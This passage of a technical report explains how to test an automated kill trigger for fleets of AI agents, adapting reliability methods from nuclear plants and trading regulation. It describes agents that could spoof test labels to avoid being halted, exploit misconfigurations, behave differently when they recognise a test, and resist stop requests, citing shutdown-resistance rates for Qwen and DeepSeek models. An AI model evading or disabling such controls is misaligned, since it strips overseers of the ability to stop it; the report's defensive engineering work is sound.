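| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means no more than one demand a year, so the company just qualifies. If its trigger has one hidden failure a year, quarterly tests would not meet even SIL 1. Monthly tests would meet SIL 1, and weekly tests would barely meet SIL 2. To meet SIL 3, the company would have to test the trigger about every 17 hours.

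A fleet of 500 agents that misbehaved at the same rate would produce ten demands a year, which counts as high demand. One failure a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, eleven times the SIL 1 limit, regardless of the test interval.

A trigger with a demand every day illustrates the reason for the split. If it breaks once a year, the next demand arrives within about a day, usually well before the next monthly test. The company then misses about one halt a year even if staff notice the first miss and repair the trigger at once. If they don't notice until the monthly test, the company misses about 15. Weekly tests would reduce the misses when staff don't notice the fault, but would do almost nothing when they do. To avoid that first miss, a company needs a trigger that fails less often or a second trigger with its own sensor.

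A company can't claim a level from this arithmetic alone. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers design, check and modify a system, and for software it relies on those requirements rather than on a failure rate. It treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they result from someone's mistake and recur whenever the same conditions do. It is therefore unclear how λ, the failure rate in the formula, applies to software.

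### Software does not wear out

Unlike a valve, which can corrode while nobody touches it, an unchanged program on an unchanged machine will do tomorrow what it did today. A sceptic could conclude that λ is zero for a software trigger and that one thorough test is enough for good.

The conclusion would hold if nothing around the trigger ever changed, but things do change. A developer might rename a field in the gateway's log, causing the trigger's logic to read every count as zero. The security team might narrow the permissions of the account that shuts down agents. A certificate might expire, or the hosting platform might withdraw an old command. Any of these changes can break the trigger without anyone touching it, and most of the people involved would have no reason to think of it.

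If a trigger depends on an AI monitor and the company replaces the monitoring model, the new model may flag different things even though the trigger's own code hasn't changed. In October 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

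So we can write λ as the number of changes a year multiplied by the probability that a change breaks the trigger. If a company makes 50 relevant changes a year and each has a 2 percent chance of breaking the trigger, λ is one a year. Both numbers are invented, but a company can count its changes and, after a few years of tests, roughly estimate the percentage.

If failures come from changes, the best time to test is straight after each change, when any failure is new. Suppose three quarters of the failures come from changes that the company makes itself and follows with a test within an hour. Together, those failures leave the trigger broken for less than an hour a year. The remaining quarter come from changes that nobody announced, such as a supplier's update. The next test of any kind finds these failures, after about five and a half days on average if the company adds a monthly test to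 the 50 irregular ones. The trigger is then unavailable 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if the same 62 tests were spread evenly over the year.

Testing after each change halves the trigger's unavailability, which is a smaller gain than one might expect. A better reason to test then is that changes cause demands on the trigger as well as failures in it. A new model or tool may behave badly in its first days, when a trigger fault introduced by the same release is still undiscovered and the next evenly spaced test might be a week away.

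Testing only after changes would also be a mistake. If the company made no changes to its own system for a year, it would run no tests, but unannounced changes by others could still break the trigger. At a rate of 0.25 failures a year, there is a 22 percent chance that the trigger would be broken by the end of that year.

The company also has to define what counts as a change, or its staff will make their own exceptions. Its definition covers changes to the gateway, the logic, the hosting platform, the access keys, the log format and the software that runs the agents. Adding an address to the approved list doesn't qualify, because it alters what the gateway blocks but not how the count reaches the logic. A company that releases software twenty times a day can't run a full test after every release, but it could group the changes that affect the trigger into one daily release and test that.

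### Whether a real firing counts as a test

Under the CUSUM rule described earlier, the company has about 28 false halts a year. Each one runs the chain from the gateway to the verifier on a working agent. Since these halts happen anyway, it seems wasteful not to count them as tests.

False halts are good tests for some faults. If the shutdown command stops working, the verifier will find the agent still running at the next false halt, 13 days later on average. A monthly test would take 15 days on average to find the same fault.

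Faults in the sensor or the logic, by contrast, can go unnoticed. If the gateway stops counting, no agent's count reaches the limit, so there is no halt for the verifier to check, and staff see only a month without halts. The trigger's record of firings is a biased sample because it leaves out every time the trigger should have fired but did not.

A long enough period without a false halt is a reason to suspect that the trigger has failed. If 28 false halts a year arrive at random, a working trigger has only a 1 percent chance of going 60 days without one. The company could have the logic alert staff after 60 quiet days. This extra check takes little effort, but it is slow, and it gets slower as the company reduces its false halts. At three a year, the quiet period would have to last a year and a half to be equally strong evidence of a failure.

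A firing also tests only the parts it used. Halting one agent doesn't show whether the platform can halt 50 at once, or whether the agents stop when the heartbeat stops. The company therefore counts a real halt as a test of the shutdown command for that agent, provided the verifier checks it against the usual pass condition. The next full test still takes place on schedule.

### What a run of passes proves

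Four quarterly tests without a failure look like a good year. If the trigger fails on a given demand with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes in a row | 95% upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
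| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Four passes do not rule out a trigger that fails on more than half of all demands. The bound is the worst case still compatible with the tests, not the best estimate of the failure rate. Someone who has inspected the code may have good reason to expect a much lower rate, but that confidence comes from the inspection rather than the tests.

The table assumes that the probability of failure stays the same throughout and that one result does not affect the next. The tests must also resemble real demands, which is doubtful if staff always test an idle agent at the same time each week. Every failed test must count, including any that staff blamed on a mistake in the test and repeated. If one test fails, the company needs 93 tests in total, instead of 59, to support the same 5 percent bound. Strictly, a repaired trigger is a new trigger, so the company should start counting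 again after a repair.

At one test a month, 59 passes take nearly five years, during which the company would make about 250 changes, so it is hard to defend the assumption that the probability of failure stays constant. The company could instead run 59 tests in a day. These would reveal an intermittent fault, such as a shutdown command that gets lost one time in ten, but would provide very little evidence about whether the trigger will still work next month. For a fault that is either present or absent, the first pass shows that it is absent, and the other 58 add no information.

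The bound also applies to λ. A year of tests without a failure is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to three hidden failures a year. If the tests were quarterly, that rate would make the trigger unavailable 30 percent of the time on average, and the probability that it was unavailable at the moment of the next test would be 53 percent, the same figure as in the table. To show that the rate is no higher than the one failure a year assumed here, the company would need three years without a failure. A young company with a new kind of agent can't wait that long, so it has to choose a cautious value for λ and set the test interval accordingly.

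### The case against frequent tests

Although daily tests look best in the table of unavailability, experience at nuclear power plants led the US regulator to cut back on required testing. The plants have tested their safety systems on fixed schedules for decades.

Lobel and Tjader (1992) reviewed the required tests at US nuclear plants in *Improvements to Technical Specifications Surveillance Requirements* (NUREG-1366), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They looked for tests that could disrupt a running plant, wear out equipment, expose workers to radiation without enough benefit, or take more staff time than their importance justified. They accepted that some testing at full power was essential, but concluded that reducing it would improve safety.

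Emergency diesel generators are the standard example of wear caused by testing. To prove that a generator could supply power within about ten seconds of an accident, plants started it from cold and loaded it quickly, which wears the engine. By 1984 the regulator was encouraging plants to do fewer of these tests because they were making the generators less reliable.

Testing also creates a risk that someone will leave equipment in the wrong position. When the accident at Three Mile Island began in March 1979, two valves that should have let emergency water through to the steam generators were closed. Staff had closed them for a routine test two days earlier, and investigators never established for certain whether anyone reopened them afterwards. Operators discovered the problem and opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The presidential commission judged that the delay had not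 significantly affected the outcome.

The regulator later let plants replace fixed intervals with intervals based on risk. The industry published a method for this, NEI 04-10, which the regulator accepted in 2007. A plant uses a model of its accident risks to estimate the effect of testing a component less often. A panel of experts reviews the proposal, and the plant monitors the component's performance after the change. The plant can then test a reliable valve of little importance less often while keeping the short interval for an important valve with a poor record.

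Of these objections, wear hardly applies to a software trigger. Human error does. Testers may switch off part of the trigger during a test, which engineers call a bypass. If the trigger is out of action for a time b during each test and the agents keep running, the unavailability becomes approximately

U ≈ λT/2 + b/T

More frequent tests reduce the time a hidden failure goes undetected but increase the time the trigger is bypassed for testing. With one hidden failure a year and a one-hour bypass per test, daily tests leave the trigger unavailable 4.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than monthly tests at 4.2 percent. The best interval is the square root of 2b/λ, where b is the length of the bypass and λ is the rate of hidden failures. Here that is five and a half days, which reduces unavailability to 1.5 percent. The company can avoid the problem by designing a test that needs no bypass,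 or by pausing the agents while the trigger is bypassed.

A forgotten bypass is worse because testing more often doesn't help. If one test in a hundred leaves the trigger switched off until the next test, the trigger is off 1 percent of the time whether the tests are daily or yearly. The company therefore has a second person, or the verifier, confirm at the end of every test that the trigger is active again.

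Then there is the cost of interrupted work. Suppose that each full test halts one working agent and costs $200, the same as a false halt. With one demand a year, the value of extra tests depends on what a missed halt would cost:

| Change of interval | Extra cost a year | Worthwhile if a missed halt costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| From yearly to monthly | $2,200 | $6,700 |
| From monthly to weekly | $8,000 | $258,000 |
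| From weekly to daily | $62,600 | $7.6 million |

The company can easily justify testing its coding agents' triggers monthly, but not daily. A firm in Knight's position could justify daily tests many times over. The calculation is a small version of the one the nuclear plants do, and like theirs it depends on a failure rate, which the company knows only roughly.

### Timetables in use

AWS's advice on emergency procedures for agents, cited earlier for its 50 percent error rate, sets out monthly, quarterly and half-yearly exercises. Using several intervals makes sense, because small exercises can be frequent and disruptive ones rare. But the procedures are for people who have to take over from agents, and practising the handover tests those people. An exercise tests a trigger only if somebody makes the trigger fire and checks the result. If a company did this only in the half-yearly exercise,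 its trigger would have an unavailability of 21 percent at one hidden failure a year, however good the monthly exercises were.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets binding rules for firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Its trading system must also switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions of the same strategy and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again, which is very close to a termination trigger. Such a limit would catch a case like Knight's runaway router.

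The regulation requires a firm to assess and validate its trading systems, governance and emergency arrangements once a year. The risk management staff write a report, the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and senior managers approve it. The regulation sets no shorter interval for testing the kill function. At a rate of one hidden failure a year, a kill function tested only for the yearly validation would be broken 37 percent of the time.

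Firms must also test a trading system before they deploy it and before any substantial update. Because trading algorithms change constantly, this change-driven testing probably catches more faults than the yearly validation does. But firms have to judge which updates are "substantial", and a firm might regard copying code to one more server, the step that Knight's technician missed, as too routine to test.

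In the yearly validation, a firm must run its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. This requirement is worth copying for agents. Heavy load slowed Knight's monitoring screen and brought down a service at OpenAI. A trigger that passes a test under light load may fail when hundreds of requests reach the gateway at once, as they might when the trigger is needed.

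### The US agencies' practices of October 2026

The most detailed official advice on stopping agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA. The US government currently uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean highly capable AI. The ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train and test such agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

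The practices focus on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's restrictions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they are not the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps investigators explain what happened, but a trigger shouldn't depend on it, because six requests to forbidden addresses look the same at the gateway whether or not someone instructed them.

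NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to write a policy that sets out in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and to have infrastructure that enforces it automatically. According to The Vanguard USA, the policy should include a shutdown after unintended activity or a failure of the controls, as well as after the monitor outages and tampering mentioned earlier. A failed test of the trigger would reasonably count as a failure of the controls, so the company's policy is to pause its agents when a full test fails. This also means that repair time is not counted as unavailability.

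National Law Review describes practices under which the operator should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents when an incident occurs. The pause is sensible because agents with the same model and tools may share the same fault. In the example fleet, one true halt could pause the other 49 agents. Because there are about 28 false halts for every true one, the company would want a person to look at the blocked requests before it paused the rest.

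Before deployment, both people and AI systems should red-team the controls, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. NIST, NSA and CISA would allow AI systems to do this only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An ordinary full test checks that the trigger fires when blocked requests accumulate, but not whether an agent can prevent those requests from being counted.

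Operators should also red-team the monitors and assume that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitor, according to National Law Review. An AI monitor that reads an agent's messages could follow an instruction hidden in one of them. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. The company's gateway count is safer from hidden instructions because the program only counts refused requests and does not interpret text.

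The conditions for a restart are the most demanding. The operator should rebuild the agents' software from versions it has verified and repair whatever the agent exploited. Monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms must all work. The operator should then check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Senior leaders must accept that risk before the agents run again. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must also not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better.

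The practices on technical controls and drills set no interval for testing, and neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions one in its account of the other practices. Tests are tied to the deployment of a control and the restart after an incident. An operator whose agents ran for two years without a known incident could therefore follow the advice on restarts without testing its shutdown mechanism again in that time. Such an operator is also the most likely to have a hidden failure, because a broken trigger does not itself cause an incident that would prompt an investigation.

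Other advice from the same months has the same gap. Australian government guidance of 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, lists testing emergency shutdown procedures as a key action but gives no frequency there, and it does not cover agents in ordinary production use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" before an organisation gives agents any access to its systems. The drill checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and stopped acting, and the organisation must run it on agents working as a team. Testing teams is a good condition, given how many agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. But a drill before first access does not test the effect of later changes.

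The company therefore sets its own timetable, using the agencies' events and adding a calendar:

| When | What the company tests |
|---|---|
| Before a new fleet or model starts work | One agent, then all 50 together |
| Within an hour of a listed change | One agent started for the purpose |
| Every month | One working agent, chosen at random |
| Every six months | All 50 agents, with twice the highest recorded number of blocked requests |
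| Before a restart after a true halt | One agent, and a replay of the incident |

The tests after changes use an agent started for the purpose, because interrupting working agents 50 times a year would cost $10,000. The monthly test uses a working agent, because an agent started for a test might have slightly different permissions. Halting the whole fleet costs $10,000 each time, at $200 an agent, and the company does it on a weekend, when most agents have finished their tasks.

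## Tests that do not halt the system

The example company halts its whole fleet only twice a year because of the cost. The problem is larger at chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a full test of the emergency systems can stop production for days. Engineers there have developed ways to test most of a safety system while the plant keeps running, and agent operators can adapt two of them.

### Moving a valve without closing it

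An emergency shutdown valve in a pipeline may stay open for months, during which nobody can tell whether it would still close. Closing it completely would show whether it works, but this often means shutting down the plant, and both the shutdown and the restart carry risks.

In a partial-stroke test, the control system closes the valve by 15 or 20 percent, checks that it has moved, and opens it again. According to *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from a Norwegian university, this shows whether the valve is stuck without disturbing the flow.

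The test cannot reveal a valve that stops halfway or leaks when closed. Its coverage, the share of hidden failures it would reveal, therefore depends on how common each kind of failure is. In an example from the slides, coverage is 65 percent. The test finds every valve that fails to start moving (32 percent of failures) or starts late (16 percent), 70 percent of valves that close too slowly (24 percent), and none of the remaining failures (28 percent).

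Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply the coverage by a score for how much engineers can trust the test result. The score comes from ten questions, such as whether staff defined success in advance and whether the equipment measures how far the valve moved. In their example, the score is 0.89, which reduces the coverage to 58 percent.

Partial-stroke testing can also cause faults or miss them. It wears some components, and a timer that fails to reset may close the valve by mistake. A faulty position sensor may report a movement that did not happen, so a stuck valve passes the test.

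### Testing one channel of four

A reactor protection system shuts down a reactor when a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. Many systems have four channels, each with its own sensor, and act when at least two channels send a shutdown signal. Staff can bypass one channel and test it while the other three protect the reactor. During the test, a shutdown still requires signals from at least two of those three.

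A system with only three channels has less room. According to a training manual from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, staff set the channel under test to call for a shutdown, so a call from either of the other two is enough. If each channel fails to respond to a real emergency 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Channels that must agree | Missed emergencies per million | Can one false signal shut down the reactor? |
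|---|---|---|
| Two of four (normal operation) | 4 | No |
| Two of three (one of four bypassed) | 298 | No |
| One of two (one of three set to "shut down") | 100 | Yes |

A bypass in the four-channel system makes a missed emergency 75 times as likely while the test lasts, which is acceptable for an hour but not for a year.

In 1985 the regulator's staff noticed that some older plants could test part of their protection systems only during outages, about every 18 months. NRC's *On-Line Testability of Protection Systems* estimates the benefit of testing every six months instead. At one plant, the unavailability of the relays (electrical switches that pass on the shutdown signal) was 0.22 percent with the longer interval and 0.072 percent with the shorter one. The λT/2 approximation predicts this threefold difference.

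The whole system gained much less. For one type of reactor, the estimated probability that the protection system would fail on demand fell by only 12 percent, because the change affected a fifth of the relays and did not address other causes of failure. The work would have cost about $300,000 a plant. The NRC also noted that more testing introduces human error and reduces redundancy, and it closed the issue without new requirements.

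The example company can apply the channel method by running two copies of its logic on separate machines, with each copy able to halt an agent on its own. Staff can then take one copy out of service for a test while the other protects the agents. But both copies read the same gateway and contain the same code, so a miscounting gateway or a programming mistake can make both fail.

### Five methods for agents

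In the examples below, the company uses the CUSUM described earlier, with its limit of 5 and its subtraction of 0.13 a minute.

The easiest test is to replay recorded runs through the logic. A program feeds old gateway records to a copy of the logic and compares the resulting halts with the halts worked out in advance. One record might be the earlier example of an agent that made a blocked request every four minutes, which the logic should halt at 10:36. If a programmer had changed the subtraction from 0.13 a minute to 0.13 a second, the total would return to zero between requests and the replay would fail. Other records can include late batches or a gateway that restarts its count. The logic must take the time from the records rather than the machine's clock, so that the program can replay a month of traffic in minutes.

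Replay would miss a change to the gateway's log format because the old records still have the old format. Shadow mode would catch it because the trigger receives live counts. The trigger records when it would have halted an agent, but its output is disconnected, so the agents work normally. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, uses the term for running the agent itself on real inputs while blocking its effects on the outside world. The survey also recommends turning the recordings into regression tests, which check that a later change hasn't broken anything. The company could add its own shadow-mode recordings to the replay collection.

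Shadow mode suits testing a new version of the trigger while the old version stays connected. Waiting for halts is slow, since even a working trigger has a 10 percent chance of recording none in 30 days. A better check is to compare the new version's totals with those from an independent program, because each of the fleet's roughly 72,000 blocked requests in 30 days provides a comparison.

Ordinary traffic still rarely reaches the limit, so the company injects artificial events at the sensor. A small program, registered as agent 51, makes six requests through the gateway in one minute, each to a different unapproved address. The fifth request brings the total to 4.90, which should not trigger a shutdown. The sixth raises it to 5.87, and the logic should order the shutdown of agent 51 within five seconds. The requests must pass through the gateway because writing the events directly into the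 log would not test the sensor.

Agent 51 has no machine to shut down. The platform sends the agent's stop command to a receiver that only acknowledges it, returning the agent's number and the time of arrival. The test can reveal an expired certificate or a lost command. Like the partial stroke, it shows that the mechanism begins to respond, but not that the platform can terminate a real agent or still has permission to do so.

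The company tests the shutdown by halting a disposable agent. It starts the agent in the usual way and gives it a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a program on the build server. A script on the agent's machine makes the six forbidden requests, the platform shuts everything down, and the verifier applies the usual pass condition. The company loses a few minutes of computing but no useful work.

| Method | Links it exercises | Links it leaves untested |
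|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logic | Gateway, live connection, command, shutdown, verifier |
| Shadow mode | Gateway, live connection and logic, mostly below the limit | Command, shutdown, verifier |
| Injected events | Gateway, live connection and logic, on both sides of the limit | Delivery of the command, shutdown, verifier |
| Acknowledging receiver | Delivery of the command | Gateway, logic, shutdown, verifier |
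| Disposable agent | The whole chain, for one new agent | Halting many agents at once, and agents with other permissions or heavier work |

### Combining partial and full tests

Injection and the acknowledging receiver together make a good partial test. Six requests enter the gateway, and an acknowledgment comes back from the platform. Suppose that this test has coverage θ and runs at intervals of τ, while a full test runs at longer intervals of T. Rausand and Lundteigen add the two kinds of hidden failure:

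U ≈ θλτ/2 + (1 − θ)λT/2

Failures that the partial test can reveal stay hidden, on average, for half the interval between partial tests, and other failures stay hidden for half the interval between full tests. With one hidden failure a year, a partial test that can reveal 80 percent of failures, monthly partial tests and a yearly full test, the formula gives 3.3 percent for the failures the partial test can reveal and 10 percent for the others, or 13.3 percent in total.

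As with the basic formula, the approximation is too high for long intervals. If n is the number of partial intervals between full tests and a = (1 − θ)λ is the rate of failures that only a full test reveals, the exact value is

U = 1 − [(1 − exp(−λτ)) / (λτ)] × [(1 − exp(−aT)) / (n(1 − exp(−aτ)))]

The first bracket is the average probability that nothing has broken since the last partial test. The second is the average probability that the partial tests missed no failure in earlier months. The result is 12.3 percent, compared with 37 percent for the yearly test alone. Quarterly full tests would achieve about the same, 12 percent, so the monthly partial tests replace three of the four full tests a year.

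Everything depends on the assumed coverage. The next table keeps the monthly and yearly tests and one demand a year:

| Coverage of the partial test | Unavailability | Missed halts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 4% | 0.4 |

If the coverage is really 60 percent, the company will miss two halts in ten years instead of about one. It can't learn this from its test results, because the partial tests can't detect the extra failures and so will pass just as often.

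More frequent partial tests can't make up for poor coverage. At 80 percent coverage, running partial tests daily instead of monthly adds 353 tests a year and reduces unavailability from 12.3 to 9.5 percent. Even continuous partial testing could not bring it below 9.4 percent. Adding a second full test each year instead reduces it to 7.9 percent.

### Estimating coverage by planting faults

The company can measure coverage by breaking the trigger deliberately. On a copy of the whole system, someone renames a log field, lets a certificate expire or removes a permission, and then runs the partial test. The coverage is the share of planted faults that the test reveals, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice. With illustrative figures, the calculation looks like this:

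| Hidden failure | Share of all failures | Share revealed by the partial test |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway miscounts, or the logic misreads its log | 30% | 100% |
| The logic has a wrong limit, rate or clock | 20% | 100% |
| The platform rejects or loses the stop command | 40% | 75% |
| The agent stops, but work that it started continues | 7% | 0% |
| The platform cannot halt many agents at once | 3% | 0% |

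The weighted sum is 30 + 20 + 30 = 80 percent. The test misses a quarter of command failures because the platform may accept a command for agent 51 while lacking permission to shut down the others. Using the same permission for all the agents would raise coverage to 90 percent and cut unavailability from 12 to 8 percent. The calculation is probably most useful for finding which part of the test the company should improve.

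Planting only a few faults gives a rough estimate of the test's coverage. If the test reveals 16 of 20 equally common faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the coverage is 56 to 94 percent, which corresponds to an unavailability of 21 down to 7 percent. If it reveals 80 of 100, the interval for the coverage is 71 to 87 percent.

A larger sample doesn't help if it contains the wrong faults. People plant the faults they can think of, and they usually designed the test with the same faults in mind. The company therefore asks someone who did not write the test to choose the faults, and adds every real failure that a full test or an incident reveals. Few people at Knight Capital, for example, would have thought to plant an old function on one of eight servers. Real failures are better evidence, but at one a year, it would take 20 years to collect 20.

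AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* gives the closest published advice for agents. It recommends deliberately causing failures, such as broken network connections, at least once a month. Operators should write down the expected behavior beforehand, keep the experiments away from production systems, and block a new release when a test fails. The advice is meant to keep agents working when something breaks, but the same method is suitable for testing a trigger. The company could cut the connection between the gateway and the logic on its copy of the system and check that the agents there stop after two minutes of silence.

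Testing a copy of the system can't reveal that a permission is missing in the real one. Planting faults shows how well the partial test detects them, but the company still has to run that test on the real trigger.

### Bypasses left in place

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the closed feedwater valves described earlier blocked both emergency lines to the steam generators. Control room lights showed that the valves were closed. According to the presidential commission's report, a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. If staff had closed and reopened the valves one at a time, forgetting to reopen one would have left the other line open.

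The NRC still tells its inspectors to look for failures to realign equipment after a test. It also limits how long parts of a protection system may be out of service. The NRC's *Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out-of-Service Times* describes a proposal for one family of reactors that would have allowed staff to bypass a faulty channel for four hours, up from two, while they tested another. For older plants, the NRC considered key-operated bypass switches.

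In the company's system, the worst bypass would send every agent's stop command to the acknowledging receiver. If staff forgot to undo it, each command would get a prompt acknowledgment, the control screen would show no fault, and no agent would stop. The company avoids this by connecting the receiver permanently to agent 51 and never redirecting real agents' commands.

Some maintenance still requires a bypass. The company allows one for at most 15 minutes, on one copy of the logic at a time, and a timer then ends it automatically. In case the timer fails, the agents' two-minute permissions also expire if the verifier cannot confirm that the trigger is active again. Even bypassing the whole trigger for 15 minutes in every monthly test would put it out of action for only 0.03 percent of the month, compared with the 1 percent calculated earlier for forgotten bypasses.

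### Markers that hide real events

A test event needs a marker that distinguishes it from a real one, or the test would halt a working agent. If the company labeled artificial requests "test" and programmed the logic to ignore anything with that label, an agent that found the label in a log could add it to its own requests and never reach the limit. Coding agents are especially likely to find it because they routinely read code and configuration files.

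The company therefore puts no label in the requests. The gateway identifies the sender by its network connection, which agents can't alter, and the logic handles agent 51 exactly like the other 50. Only the platform treats it differently, after the logic has produced a halt decision. To check this, the company occasionally has a disposable agent make six forbidden requests falsely marked as coming from agent 51. The test passes only if the trigger halts the disposable agent.

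Artificial events can also distort later calibration. Daily tests with six requests each add 2,190 blocked requests a year from an agent that does no work. Staff should exclude these requests when using recorded traffic to set a threshold, but keep them in the original log.

### Alarms that staff learn to dismiss

Software can compare the result of each daily test with the expected result and contact a person only when the test fails or doesn't run. If every test sent staff a message, they would receive 365 test messages a year, plus 28 about false halts and one about a true halt. Only one message in 394 would concern a misbehaving agent, and staff would soon stop reading them.

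Staff who know about a test can also easily dismiss a real alarm as part of it, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of 27 June 2026. OpenAI was testing agents rather than a trigger, but the same mistake could occur here. The company attributes an alarm to the test only if it concerns agent 51 and falls within the planned minute, and treats anything else that happens during a test as real.

The company should also check how people respond. AWS recommends quarterly exercises in which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises its procedures under time pressure. The company could use some of these exercises to see whether the person on call reads the blocked requests before approving a restart.

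### Agents that recognise a test

Replay, shadow mode and injection do not depend on an agent's cooperation, so an agent cannot spoil these tests by behaving well. A disposable agent might spoil a test of its own shutdown if it notices that it has an odd task and no real users, and so stops more readily than it would in ordinary work.

A stop request can reveal that a session is a test. In *ShutdownMod*, two outside models judged how likely it was that a recorded developer session was a test, and their average estimate rose from 43 percent without the stop request to 79 percent with it. The average was 85 percent when the request came early in the session and 74 percent when it came near the end. The tested agents may have judged differently.

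When the request arrives also affects compliance. On the command-line tasks, the Qwen model resisted 21.6 percent of requests at the start of the recording and 2.9 percent at the end. On the software bugs, DeepSeek's resistance rose from 1.6 percent at the start to 6.1 percent at the end. A company that always tested at the same point could easily underestimate how often its agent resists.

Stated refusals are also a poor measure of noncompliance. When agents failed to comply on the software bugs, only 17 percent of their replies were formal refusals or postponements. Most replies just gave the next command. A test should therefore record what the agent does after the request as well as its answer.

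The company's test of its trigger avoids most of these problems because neither the script nor the pass condition depends on the model's replies. The company can study resistance separately by starting disposable agents from recordings of ordinary work and interrupting them at random points. Neither method can rule out an agent that behaves well when it suspects a test and otherwise tries to disable the trigger. This is another reason to keep the trigger's settings and keys where no agent can reach them.

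### Whether partial tests can replace a full test

Partial tests can replace some full tests, but not all. If the company ran monthly partial tests with 80 percent coverage and no full test for five years, the trigger would be unavailable 39 percent of the time on average. That is slightly worse than with a yearly full test and no partial tests. By the end of the five years, there would be a 63 percent chance that the trigger had a fault that the partial tests cannot detect.

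The full test can be needed even if it rarely finds a fault. With monthly partial tests at 80 percent coverage, each yearly full test has only an 18 percent chance of finding a fault that they missed. The chance of four clean years in a row is therefore 45 percent, so such a run is weak grounds for dropping the test.

US nuclear rules allow a limited exception. An NRC guide requires tests of both the signals that start a safety action and the equipment that carries it out. One applicant claimed to comply with the guide but listed eight functions that it did not test while the reactor was running. In a draft position on that case, the NRC (2015) explains that the guide allows some of this equipment to go untested during operation, but does not allow any part of the protection system itself to be excluded. A comparable rule for agents would let an operator postpone an actual shutdown until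 it does no harm, but would still require tests of the gateway, logic and command during normal work.

That postponement is short for agents. A pipeline valve may have to stay open for a year, but a coding agent finishes its task within hours or days, and the platform then shuts it down. The company could use the trigger for some of those shutdowns. Once the agent has saved its work, a script on its machine makes six forbidden requests to set off the trigger, and the verifier checks that the agent has halted. This tests a real agent with its real permissions without interrupting any work. It doesn't show what happens to an agent in the middle of a large job, so the monthly test of a working agent and the half-yearly halt of the whole fleet are still useful.

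Even a full test can miss faults. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* distinguishes partial tests, which are deliberately limited in scope, from imperfect tests, which miss faults because of the test conditions or how staff carry them out. In an example from *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, published by the safety consultancy exida, fully closing a valve reveals only 60 percent of its hidden failures.

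The company's full test also misses some failures, such as agents finding a network route around the gateway. If no test detects 5 percent of the trigger's failures, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one such failure will have occurred after ten years. Industrial plants limit this problem with periodic overhauls that restore equipment to as-new condition. The company's equivalent is to rebuild the trigger from reviewed code every few years and search again for every route an agent can use to reach the outside world.

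## Records that show whether the trigger worked

Suppose the example company raises its CUSUM limit from 5 to 7, which cuts false halts from 28 a year to about one every three and a half years. Twelve months later, the trigger has not halted any agents. The list of halts would be empty whether every agent had behaved well or the trigger had been broken since the change.

Records of traffic below the limit can distinguish the two. Fifty normal agents make about 100 blocked requests an hour. If requests arrive independently, the chance of ten minutes without any is about one in 17 million. A gateway that keeps sending heartbeats but reports no blocked requests for ten busy minutes has therefore almost certainly stopped counting. Ten minutes of these records can show more about whether the gateway is counting than a year without halts can. At night, when many agents are idle, the company compares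 blocked requests with permitted ones, because a broken counter may report no blocked requests while permitted traffic continues.

### The records an auditor needs

An auditor checking whether the trigger worked on a given day has to trace each step from the rule to the confirmed halt. Each record in the table contains information that the others lack.

| Record | Question it settles |
|---|---|
| The rule, its version and its dates | Which limit applied that day? |
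| Blocked requests, with the gateway's time stamps | What did the logic have to work with? |
| Totals, including those below the limit | Was the logic calculating on a quiet day? |
| Heartbeats | Did silence mean no requests or no sensor? |
| Decisions to halt and not to halt | Did the logic apply the rule? |
| Commands | Did a decision lead to an order? |
| Acknowledgements | Did the order arrive? |
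| The verifier's results | Did the agent and its work stop? |
| Bypasses, with start and end | Was the trigger switched on? |
| Overrides | Did a person cancel a halt or change a limit? |
| Every planned test and its result | How often did the trigger fail? |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends much the same record for decisions that permit an agent's action. The record should contain the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. A policy layer should write it so that nobody has to rely on the model's own reasoning.

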